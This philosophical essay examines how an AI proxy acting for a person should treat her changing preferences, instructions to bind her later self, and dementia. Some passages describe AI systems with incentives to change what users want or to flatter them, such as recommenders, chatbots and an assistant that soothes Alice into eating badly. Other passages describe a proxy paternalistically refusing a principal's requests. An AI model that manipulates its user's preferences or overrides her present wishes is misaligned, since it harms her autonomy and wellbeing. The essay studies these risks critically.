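Suppose Marta is learning Italian. She values an evening of study at 1 and an evening on a news feed at 0. But a single evening on the feed would change her values to 0 for study and 3 for the feed. Her proxy arranges her next three evenings.

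| Plan | By her preferences at the time | By her final preferences | By her initial preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study every evening | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Feed every evening | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 0 |

Two of the three standards reward the proxy for changing Marta's preferences. The feed scores higher by her final preferences even if the proxy plans only one evening ahead, because one evening is enough to change them. By her preferences at the time, the feed scores lower over one evening (0 against 1) but higher over two (3 against 2).

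Even if the first evening on the feed were worth −20 points to her, the feed's total would overtake study's on the twelfth evening, with 13 points against 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person can get a higher average reward after the change than before it, maximising her reward at each moment will favour causing the change once the AI plans far enough ahead.

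Marta's initial preferences look safer only because the example begins before she takes to the feed. Suppose she installs the proxy a week afterward. Her initial preferences are now 3 for the feed and 0 for study. The proxy would keep her on the feed, and if she later went back to Italian, it would have reason to lure her back to the feed. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

You can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is objectionable. If the feed were a choir, the same table would describe a proxy that got a lonely woman to try singing. *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* discusses a similar case. Faith wants to be an astronaut, but she could take a pill that changes this desire and become a pilot instead. If her reasons depend only on how well her life scores, and both lives score the same, she has as much reason to take the pill as to become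 an astronaut. A proxy that maximised such a score would not distinguish between giving Marta what she wants and changing what she wants.

### Eight objectives and their problems

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could pursue when preferences change. The third column of the table applies each to the original study example, assuming Marta would study every evening if the proxy did nothing.

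| Objective | What it maximises | What it recommends for Marta | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Reward by her preferences at each moment | Feed | Rewards changing her if she becomes easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Reward by her preferences at the end | Feed | Ignores everything her earlier selves objected to |
| Initial reward | Reward by her preferences at the start | Study | Can lock in old preferences |
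| Natural shifts reward | Reward by the preferences she would have had without the AI | Study | Gives up on helping her preferences improve beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only plans that leave the natural course of her preferences unchanged | Study | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Reward from the next step only | Study | Misses delayed harm and limits what the AI can do |
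| Privileged reward | Reward by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose the correct set |
| ParetoUD | Benefit over inaction, with no loss by any preferences she could reach | Study | May permit only inaction |

Some objectives that give the right answer for Marta fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he was one he would hate it. An assistant that used his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, since without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. An assistant that looked only one step ahead would recommend clickbait, which users enjoy now but regret once they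 lose trust in the recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. A plan must do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing plan scores higher under some reward function and lower under none. In Marta's case, even a plan that put her on the feed for only the last of the three evenings would fail, because it would score 2 under her initial preferences and inaction would score 3.

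Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so ParetoUD would probably recommend it much of the time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that inaction can be hard to define. It would be hard to define for Marta's proxy. If the proxy has filtered her mail for two years, doing nothing could mean continuing to filter it or letting everything through, and either might affect what she comes to want.

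Kanwal and Tran would instead accept some influence, within limits. They would restrict how much a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values can conflict. They would also require *reflective endorsement*, meaning that the person, looking back with her final preferences, must not be too dissatisfied with how things went. This second condition would not protect Marta from the feed, because after three evenings she would be delighted with it. The first might, as long as she still thought of herself as someone learning Italian. If the feed eroded that too, the conflict would disappear and the first condition would no longer protect her. Kanwal and Tran therefore need the limits on manipulation that they also call for.

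Some ordinary products are already trained in ways that resemble these objectives. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems that learn from clicks to the real-time objective, and the usual chatbot training, in which people judge finished answers, to the final-reward objective. The second comparison may help to explain why chatbots flatter. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants typically aim at whatever preferences they currently infer, and so ignore changes in the user. A proxy trained in these ways could have an incentive to make its principal easier to please, even if nobody intended it.

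### Which of the principal's selves should count

The simplest philosophical position is that the proxy should defer to Marta as she is now. Its authority comes from her. Her past self can no longer exercise that authority and her future self can't exercise it yet, so if she is capable and sincere, her present instructions settle what the proxy may do. (Instructions she once gave in order to bind her later self are a special case.)

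The main objection to deferring to the present self is that the proxy may have shaped that self. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is content, but the Alice who asked for help would be horrified. A defender of deference can reply that a duty to follow the present self's instructions doesn't permit the proxy to manufacture them. This is a good reply, but it means deference needs a separate rule about how the proxy may influence its principal.

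Deferring to the self that will live with the results doesn't solve the problem either. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, describes someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single, so she will wish she had chosen differently in either case.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that a person should score each possible life with a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value it. His reason is that her present self decides on behalf of all these selves, which may have different values, and someone who decides for a group should take account of its members' values.

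In the study example, Marta's first and later selves both value a life of study at 3. Her first self values a life on the feed at 0, and the later self that the feed creates values it at 9. If the later self has weight *w*, the feed scores 9*w* and beats study's 3 whenever *w* is more than one third. This assumes that a 3 from one self means as much as a 3 from another, which Pettigrew treats as a separate problem.

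Pettigrew (2022) discusses a similar case about adoption in *Nudging for changing selves*. Someone assigns a value of 12 to a child-free life and 8 to parenthood, but would assign 128 to parenthood after adopting a child. With a weight of three quarters on the present self and one quarter on the later one, parenthood scores 38 and the child-free life 12. With the same weights, the feed would score 2.25, which is lower than study.

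Pettigrew uses these totals to judge nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether people would approve of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that a nudge could pass this test simply by changing the person's values. Pettigrew would require the weighted total to favour the nudge both before and after it. With the weights above, steering Marta to the feed would fail Pettigrew's test, even if she later thanked the proxy.

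The main objection is that the theory leaves the weights almost entirely open. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that he will later want to keep the money. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer, which favours Fernando's present generosity. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who is selfish now and will be generous later, and the same reasoning would have her bind herself to selfishness. One could answer that morally better preferences deserve more weight, but then that moral judgement mostly determines the answer. Pettigrew replies that philosophy can offer people considerations for setting their weights without dictating them, and Burri doubts that any decision theory can do much better.

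This freedom is more worrying when a proxy does the calculation. If it sets *w* at 0.3, Marta studies Italian, and at 0.4 she gets the feed, so the weights should come from her. If she has never thought about them, the proxy can describe the two futures and let her choose, but it should not pick a weight to produce the outcome it predicts she will come to like.

### Old ambitions and experiences she has not had

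Parfit raises a problem about desires that a person has given up. When he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did later lose the desire. If what matters is fulfilling the desires of a whole life, the old desire seems to give him a reason to write poems now, which is hard to believe. But if he can ignore it because he no longer has it, it is less obvious why he should care about desires he doesn't have yet. In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) makes a related point against the self-interest theory of rationality, which treats differences between people as supremely important and differences between times in one life as unimportant.

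Blandine spent years practising music and studying, then abruptly lost interest in music and wanted to be a physicist. Pettigrew argues that she may give some weight to the values of the past selves whose sacrifices she benefits from, and that in some cases she is obliged to. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide anything partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Roshni, whose grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and hoped she would go to university. Few people would object if Roshni let that hope tip a close decision after her grandmother's death, and Blandine's past selves made similar sacrifices for her.

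Even if Pettigrew is right, that doesn't mean a proxy should enforce the debt. Marta should decide how to repay whatever she owes her past self, who spent ten years learning the piano. When she asks the proxy to sell the piano, it can remind her of those years, but if she still wants to sell, it should find a buyer.

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience concerns changes that haven't happened yet. A person can learn what some experiences are like, such as becoming a parent, only by having them, and they may also change what she values. How good such an experience would be for her depends partly on what it is like, so she can't properly assign it a value beforehand. This means she can't use the usual method of comparing expected values.

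One response, which Pettigrew discusses, is to treat Marta's future values as another uncertainty and estimate them from what happened to other people. Paul replies that a decision made this way is no longer authentically hers. Proxies make this dispute more practical, since a system trained on millions of life stories might predict quite accurately that Marta would love living abroad. The prediction could help her as a friend's advice would. But if the proxy quietly arranged her life around it, she would have no part in deciding who to become.

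### Serving values rather than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the search for the right set of preferences is a mistake. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, often in response to a particular situation, so preferences are not the most basic fact about what someone cares about.
2. Preferences change, and some of these changes leave a person no better or worse informed than before.
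3. When earlier and later preferences conflict in this way, the preferences themselves can't settle which of them an AI should serve.
4. The AI therefore needs a standard from outside them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that what she wants in one situation carries over to another, and it doesn't claim to know the best answer to a hard choice. It recognises that her values can sometimes take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting her. It also respects other people's interests. Her preferences are still important evidence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching them can work well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries.

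Two parts of this ideal could conflict in practice. If values can take priority over requests, a proxy might refuse to cancel Marta's Italian lessons because it has decided that she "really" values learning. That would be old-fashioned paternalism, though based on better data. The standard is also vague because it distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable ways of changing someone but doesn't define exactly where the line falls.

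Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that society should negotiate the standard, and that developers can train assistants on human judgements about good assistance. They also say that an assistant should respect the person's autonomy. The ideal most plausibly restricts the proxy's conduct rather than Marta's choices. The proxy may remind her why she started the lessons, but it should not decide that she has to continue them. Read this way, the ideal fits well with deferring to her present self, and it adds the rule about influence that deference lacked.

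### Telling a change of mind from an inconsistent answer

All these positions assume that the principal has a preference that can change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested how stable people's moral preferences are over a couple of weeks in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes.

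Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results come from the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They did so more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs and when their way of deciding used more features. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models for two sessions matched slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12).

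They then trained AI models to predict the answers. Small neural networks, each trained on one participant's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict a choice that the same person makes differently twice in an afternoon. But for the least stable group, the individual networks also got worse as participants answered more questions after the training, clearly in three of the four sessions tested. A proxy trained on someone like this would need updating and would still make mistakes right after an update.

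The choices alone could not show why people had changed their minds. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system needs people's reasons as well as their choices. Their participants were also judging imaginary strangers over a few days, so Marta could reverse decisions about her own affairs at quite a different rate.

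A proxy can still use such a rate to judge how much a surprising answer should count. Let *p* be the probability that Marta's preference has changed before she answers, and *e* the chance that she gives an answer that doesn't match her actual preference. If she contradicts her record once, the probability of a real change becomes

*p*(1 − *e*) / [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*].

If *e* is 15% and *p* is 7.6%, the earlier estimate for a single preference after one life event, one contrary answer raises the probability of a real change to 32%. A second raises it to 73% and a third to 94%, provided her earlier answers don't influence her later ones. Asking the same question three times in one sitting would not meet that condition. The proxy would do better to ask on different days, in neutral words, and at least once when she isn't tired or hungry.

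The proxy should use these percentages to decide what to believe, not whether to obey. If Marta tells it to stop the donation, it should stop, even if there is only a 32% chance that her values have changed, because she has authority over the money whether or not she is being consistent. But it should put off changing the rest of its record about her. For example, it shouldn't yet conclude that she no longer wants to give to charity at all and decline the next appeal on her behalf.

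A proxy may learn things from the principal's reasons that it can't learn by repeating a question. Pettigrew compares two lifelong atheists who each ask for a priest on their deathbed. Bill is terrified of dying, and Pettigrew thinks he probably still holds his old values but fear is keeping him from acting on them. Brenda found God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, days before a car accident, when she thought she had years to live. Their requests are identical, but a proxy that had asked why they wanted a priest would have reason to think only Brenda had changed her mind. It should still call a priest for Bill if he still wanted one.

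## Instructions to ignore one's later self

Suppose that Bill, the atheist who asks for a priest because he is terrified of dying, had told his proxy years earlier that he might panic at the end and that it should ignore any request for a priest. This is a self-binding instruction, which tells the proxy to disregard a specified later wish of the person who gives it. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero of the *Odyssey*, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song, and told them to ignore him when he begged to be untied.

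Marta wants such an instruction for a more ordinary reason. She bids in online auctions late at night and regrets it in the morning. In January she tells her proxy to spend no more than $300 a month beyond her regular bills and groceries, and to refuse if she asks it to lift the limit.

Without the last clause, the limit would be a standing preference, which she could replace whenever she liked. The limit also differs from a promise to someone else, such as her brother, who would have a claim on her and could release her from it. An advance directive applies once she has lost capacity, whereas the spending limit has to work while she still has it, or while people disagree about whether she does. Dutch law makes a similar distinction. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, it has recognised binding advance refusals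 of treatment since 1995, and since 2008 it has recognised requests for treatment that the patient may later resist.

### The case for refusing

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster defined binding oneself roughly as making one decision now to make a later one more likely, by setting something in motion in the outside world, so giving your cigarettes to a friend counts but privately resolving to stop smoking doesn't. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) treated self-control as a contest between selves who take turns in charge, each trying to outmanoeuvre the other. His *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) extended this idea to ethics and law, where other people may have to decide which self to help.

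Unlike Ulysses and the smoker, who expect a passing temptation, Parfit's Russian nobleman expects to change permanently. He is a young socialist who will inherit vast estates, and he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to withhold that consent even if he later asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he asks, and she refuses. Parfit thinks she can reasonably see herself as bound to the young man, who no longer exists to release her.

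Applied to Marta's limit, the argument for obeying the earlier self goes like this:

1. Marta's authority over her money includes authority to restrict what she can later do with it.
2. Her instruction covers the request she is now making.
3. The request comes from a passing state that distorts her judgement.
4. When she gave the instruction, she knew enough about her future to judge what she would need.
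5. The proxy should therefore refuse.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, disputes the claim about authority. Parfit's defence of the wife depends on treating the middle-aged husband as a new self. But on Parfit's own view, one self can't bind another by a promise, so the young man had no right to give away an inheritance that belongs to his later self. The husband also keeps many of his memories, character traits and projects. If that makes him partly the same self, he is partly entitled to release his wife from her promise.

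Marta is plainly the same person three weeks later, so the authority that let her set the limit should also let her lift it. A defender of such instructions can point out that people often restrict themselves, for instance by putting savings in an account that requires 90 days' notice. This is a good reason to let Marta make her limit slow to lift, but it doesn't show that she can make it impossible to lift.

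The wording of her instruction may also cover cases she didn't mean it to. She set the limit with auctions in mind, but now a pipe has burst and the plumber wants $600.

It is also hard to tell whether a request comes from a passing state. The nobleman may have grown greedy, or learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. Marta may want $900 because she can't resist a clock, or because she has started a small business repairing them. A proxy that has only the time and amount of her request can't distinguish the two cases.

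### How well people foresee their own changes

The assumption that Marta knew enough about her future can be tested. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade or would change in the next. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. They also overpaid for future chances to enjoy things they liked at the time.

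Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on memories rather than data on actual change. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap between remembered and predicted change could appear even when their predictions are right.

A survey that questioned the same American adults three times, about nine years apart, allowed a better test of the illusion, though only for life satisfaction. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) reports that 36% of people expected too little change, 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much, and concludes that the illusion doesn't describe most people. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) analysed the same survey and found that people on average underestimated how much their life satisfaction would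 change.

Both results can be true. More people expected too little change than too much, but the average error was small. In Busseri and Harris's sample, people predicted a change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings changed by 0.97. Some of that gap may be noise, because a person whose satisfaction hasn't changed can still answer 7 one year and 8 another.

People still expect to change somewhat. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek, 2022) found that students expected to become calmer and more dependable over ten years. Beliefs about people in general, though, do seem to lean towards stability. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated personality traits as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else on a list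 of 25 characteristics, but data on 166,971 people showed these traits changing about as much as many of the others.

This evidence counts more against an instruction meant to last ten years than against one meant to last a weekend. It also bears less directly on self-binding than it might seem to, because the nobleman correctly predicts that he will change and so isn't under the illusion. He may be wrong, though, to assume that his later view will be the worse one.

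### Self-binding in psychiatry and gambling

In psychiatry, a self-binding directive lets a patient, while well, consent to compulsory treatment in a later crisis and instruct clinicians to overrule her refusal. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) uses a 2017 survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Respondents were asked whether it was a good idea for a person to state that others should respect her care plan even if she disagreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no. The researchers analysed written reasons from 565 of them, of whom 82% were in favour. Of those in favour, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking.

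Only 5.6% of the 20,134 people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, even counting carers. Respondents also read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 thought their judgement when unwell was still valid. One said that mania made them happy and productive. Another worried that they might change their mind while well and forget to update the plan, so clinicians would enforce an outdated preference.

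Most respondents seemed to assume that clinicians would use a directive only after the patient had lost capacity. Their support is therefore weak evidence for letting a proxy overrule Marta while she still has capacity.

The Netherlands made such directives enforceable in 2008. Under its earlier law, published in the official gazette Staatsblad (2006), each directive lasted a year and the patient could renew it. The current act, whose text Internetconsultatie.nl published with draft amendments, lets anyone aged 16 or over who can reasonably judge her interests draw up a directive with her clinician. They specify what will trigger compulsory care, what it may include, how long it may last and when the directive expires. An independent doctor or other approved expert assesses her capacity. She can withdraw the directive, but withdrawal has to meet the same requirements, so she can't cancel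 it in a crisis just by saying so. Once the conditions for compulsory care are met, clinicians still need a court's authorisation, according to a factsheet from the care provider Fivoor (2020).

In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most thought directives increased patients' autonomy. Many valued the chance to start treatment before a patient became dangerous. The policy expert said that simply having a directive reassured some patients enough to continue treatment voluntarily.

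The difficulties were mostly practical. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to say when excitement became illness. Another patient's sister warned clinicians that the patient was getting worse. They had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right. In one case the hospital ward only learned of a directive a week after admission. A crisis could develop faster than a court could rule, and the draft amendments would let treatment begin while a judge considers the request. Few Dutch patients complete a directive, and van Melle and colleagues warn that those who do, and the professionals who help them, probably have a higher opinion of directives than others would.

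Gambling self-exclusion binds a person without requiring a finding about her capacity. In Britain, she can sign up to GAMSTOP, a free scheme that shuts her out of licensed gambling websites for six months, one year or five years. She can't end the exclusion early, however sincerely she asks. Software can easily enforce this rule because it only has to match a name against a list. But the scheme doesn't restrict her money, and she can still find an unlicensed site. Its effect is hard to measure because people who sign up have already decided to cut down and might have done so anyway.

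### A proxy that guards a spending limit

Marta could ask her proxy to enforce the $300 limit in several ways. The table shows how a proxy that made no exceptions would handle an impulsive bid, a settled change of mind and the burst pipe under each method.

| Rule | Late-night bid | Settled change of mind | Burst pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute refusal | Blocks it | Blocks it for good | Blocks the repair |
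| 48-hour wait | Blocks it if the urge passes | Allows it after two days | Delays the repair |
| Her brother's consent | Blocks it if he says no | Leaves it to him | Allows the repair if he answers and agrees |
| Refusal that lapses after a year | Blocks it until then | Blocks it until then | Blocks the repair until then |

Absolute refusal is the only rule that reliably stops the bid, but it makes no allowance for Marta being right. Unless she has locked the money away, she can also get around it by paying with her own card or switching the proxy off (whether the law lets her give up that power is a separate question). The refusal then makes the bid somewhat harder and leaves her without help on the day the pipe bursts.

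A waiting period filters out requests that don't last, so it works only if it is longer than the state it guards against. Suppose half of Marta's requests to lift the limit are urges and half are considered, and that 10% of the urges and 95% of the considered requests last 48 hours. About 90% of the requests she confirms will then be considered ones. But if she is manic and 90% of the urges last that long, the figure falls to 51%, barely above the 50% without a waiting period.

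Unlike a timer, a second person can use judgement. Marta's brother would probably approve the plumber and question the clock. But he may be asleep, or he may like being in control. One respondent in Gergel and colleagues' survey opposed self-binding partly because their family was "very controlling". Beck notes that the nobleman's wife will also have changed over 20 years. Similarly, Marta's brother may no longer be someone she would choose.

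An instruction that expires, as the Dutch directives did after one year, limits the damage from a wrong forecast. But the expiry date could fall in the middle of a bad month, so the proxy should ask the principal a few weeks early, while she is calm, whether she wants to renew it.

The best default for a capable principal is probably a short wait, with a yearly expiry date and a list of exceptions for emergencies. Marta then keeps the final say and gives up only speed. Someone whose episodes last weeks has more reason to add a second person, and to choose that person while well.

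### Stopping at once and doing more later

A simpler proposal would cover many instructions at once by making any request to stop or do less take effect immediately, while allowing the proxy to delay a request to do more. British rules for online gambling already treat deposit limits this way. A customer can lower her limit immediately but must wait 24 hours and then confirm before raising it. The proposal treats the two kinds of request differently because a mistaken stop usually causes only a day's delay, whereas a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. It also prevents a proxy from using Marta's old instructions as a reason to keep acting against her present ones.

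The rule first fails when a request's wording doesn't match its effect. "Stop blocking my bids" is worded as a request to stop, but it results in Marta spending more. The proxy has to consider what will happen to her money rather than the verb she uses, and even that doesn't always give a clear answer. If she asks it to stop moving $100 a month into savings, it will do less and she will have more to spend.

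Some delays are also worse than the spending they prevent, as with the plumber or a flight to see Marta's dying brother. Some requests to stop can do lasting harm. If Marta is depressed and tells the proxy to stop ordering food or to cancel her home insurance, obeying is more dangerous than carrying on. Stopping halfway can also leave her worse off, for example when the proxy has given notice on her old flat but hasn't yet signed the lease on a new one.

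Most of these cases are easier if the rule treats stopping the proxy separately from undoing its work. When Marta says stop, the proxy should take no further steps in her name and should immediately tell her what will lapse and when. Cancelling an insurance policy is a new act, so the proxy can wait a day before doing it. If a premium goes unpaid, she often still has some time to reconsider. The proxy can also alert her brother when she stops buying food, if she asked it to in advance.

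This version still conflicts with psychiatric directives, since patients write them so that "stop treating me" will not take effect at once. A psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about a Dutch directive that called for immediate admission and medication if the patient developed manic symptoms and reduced or stopped her medication. Dutch law permits this only if her capacity is independently assessed when she signs and a court authorises it when she resists. A proxy has neither the assessment nor the authorisation, so if Marta tells it to stop ordering her medication, it should stop and contact the clinician she named in her directive.

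## When the principal loses the capacity to decide

If Marta refuses her medication, the proxy can inform her clinician, but it can't determine whether she has the capacity to refuse. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice. Failing any one of these is enough. The assessor must start by presuming capacity, and can't conclude otherwise just because the choice looks foolish.

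The test applies to one decision at one time. Suppose Marta now has Alzheimer's disease. She can still choose her dinner, but if a surgeon explains that an operation would ease her pain and might kill her, she may understand both points and then forget the risk before she can weigh it. Her capacity may also vary. An infection, a new drug or a bad night can impair it for days, and some people with dementia think more clearly in the morning. If the operation can wait until morning, the surgeon should ask her again then.

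A proxy therefore shouldn't have a single "capacity lost" setting that takes every decision away from Marta at once. It can note the hours when she is clearest and suggest them to her doctor, who has to assess her capacity.

An advance directive gives instructions for decisions that its writer may later be unable to make. She writes it while she has capacity, usually to refuse certain treatments in certain conditions. Before doctors follow it, they need to know that she had capacity when she wrote it and that her present condition is the one she described. Often her condition only partly matches the description. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) points out that no directive is detailed enough to give clear instructions for every clinical situation.

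Suppose Marta's instruction is clear. At 68, she told her proxy that if she ever had dementia and no longer recognised her brother, she didn't want antibiotics for pneumonia. At 74, she has pneumonia and mistakes her brother for a neighbour. She hums along to the radio, enjoys her meals and holds out her hand when the nurse brings tablets. She had capacity when she gave the instruction and meant it, but she now seems to want to get better.

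### Dworkin's case for the earlier self

Philosophers usually discuss this conflict through a real patient called Margo, whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. She had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still capable of deciding, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia.

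Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which are in things a person enjoys, from critical interests, which concern what she thinks makes her life a good one. She can be wrong about her critical interests. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* gives the example of a casual golfer, whose interest in golf is experiential because people who don't enjoy golf aren't making a mistake. Someone who neglects her children for 20 years, however, may well be making a mistake, even if she enjoys herself.

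Dworkin's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Critical interests generally matter more than experiential ones.
2. Events can serve or damage a person's critical interests even if she no longer knows or cares about them.
3. A person with advanced dementia can't form new critical interests, so the ones she had before still stand.
4. Margo's critical interests included not ending her life in dementia.
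5. Treating her pneumonia would therefore be worse for her overall, however happy she is.

He also argued that people have a right to make their own choices, even bad ones, because this lets them shape their lives around their own values. Margo can no longer do this, so in his view her present wishes lack the authority of her directive, which was the last decision she made while she still could. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* notes that Dworkin thought it crueller to ignore the directive than to let her die.

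The second step is more plausible than it may look, because most people would think a man worse off if his wife had secretly despised him for 30 years, even if he died happy. But he loses nothing he would have noticed, while Margo would lose the rest of her life.

Marta's diet is a less serious case. She gave up meat for the sake of animals, but now, in a care home, she reaches for her neighbour's chicken. If her vegetarianism was a critical interest, Dworkin's argument supports keeping meat off her plate. If she had stopped liking the taste, the interest was experiential, and her new taste should replace the old one. A proxy that had stored only "no meat" couldn't tell the carers which kind of interest it was, so a proxy should record her reasons while she can still give them.

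### Dresser's case for the present patient

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). On her view, the interests of a patient who can no longer decide for herself depend on her present physical and mental abilities. Margo can enjoy painting and suffer from breathlessness, but she can't care whether her life makes a fitting whole, so withholding antibiotics on that ground serves no interest she has. Dresser also doubted that directives deserve the respect Dworkin gave them. People often write them with little idea of what dementia is like, and nobody has to discuss the choice with them first. Many people also take life as it comes, without a settled view of how it should end.

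For Margo, this means treating the pneumonia. Marta should get her tablets too, and probably the chicken. Dresser's view doesn't always require treatment, though. If Marta could survive only with weeks on a drip that she kept trying to pull out, her present interests might also count against treating her.

Some acts, though, seem to wrong a patient without harming her present interests. Suppose a carer films Marta singing in her nightdress and posts the video for strangers to laugh at. Marta laughs too, but she used to be very private and would have been mortified. Dresser could reply that the carer insults Marta as she is now, but it is hard to explain the insult without mentioning the woman she used to be.

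One can also accept Dresser's account of what is good for Margo and still follow the directive. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* separates what is good for a patient from what people should do all things considered, since respect for her earlier choice may outweigh her present good. Dworkin tried to show that her good and her autonomy both supported following the directive. If only her autonomy does, following it means accepting a loss to a contented woman, and the directive's defenders have to explain why respect for her earlier choice justifies that loss.

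### Whether a person with dementia can still value things

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies that dementia always ends a person's capacity for critical interests or autonomy. On her account, valuing something is more than wanting it. Someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and judges herself by how well she lives up to it. A person can do both without remembering her whole life or seeing it as a story.

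One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's disease who took part in a research project. He regarded it as serious work and looked down on the games at his day centre. He would have needed help to plan his week, but he knew which part of it mattered to him.

Jaworska similarly holds that the core of autonomy is the ability to decide what values to live by, and that other people can help a person act on them. Suppose Marta insists on doubling her donation to the animal sanctuary because "somebody has to look after them", but can't understand that she would then be unable to pay for her care. Her brother, if he has legal authority over her money, could follow her values by keeping the donation at a level she can afford and taking her to see the animals.

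Firlik's description doesn't settle whether Margo still values anything. If painting merely pleases her, Jaworska's argument gives it no special weight. If she is proud of her pictures and ashamed on days when she can't paint, she may have a critical interest that didn't exist when she signed the directive. Similarly, Marta's reaching for the chicken shows a desire. If she also said that she had been silly to fuss about animals all those years, that would look more like a change in her values, though she might just be repeating something she had heard at the next table.

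Jaworska's argument probably applies to many people in the early and middle stages of dementia. It helps less near the end, when many directives apply and pride and shame may also be gone. To apply it, carers must also distinguish a value from a habit in someone who can barely explain herself. A proxy could help by keeping the patient's own words and the circumstances in which she said them. If it recorded only that she had "accepted chicken", carers would lose the evidence they need to make that distinction.

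### Whether she is still the same person

A more radical objection is that Margo is not the person who signed the directive, because that person no longer exists. On theories like Parfit's, a person continues through connections of memory, character and intention. If dementia breaks enough of them, the patient may be someone new. In that case, the signer had no more right to refuse antibiotics for her than for a stranger.

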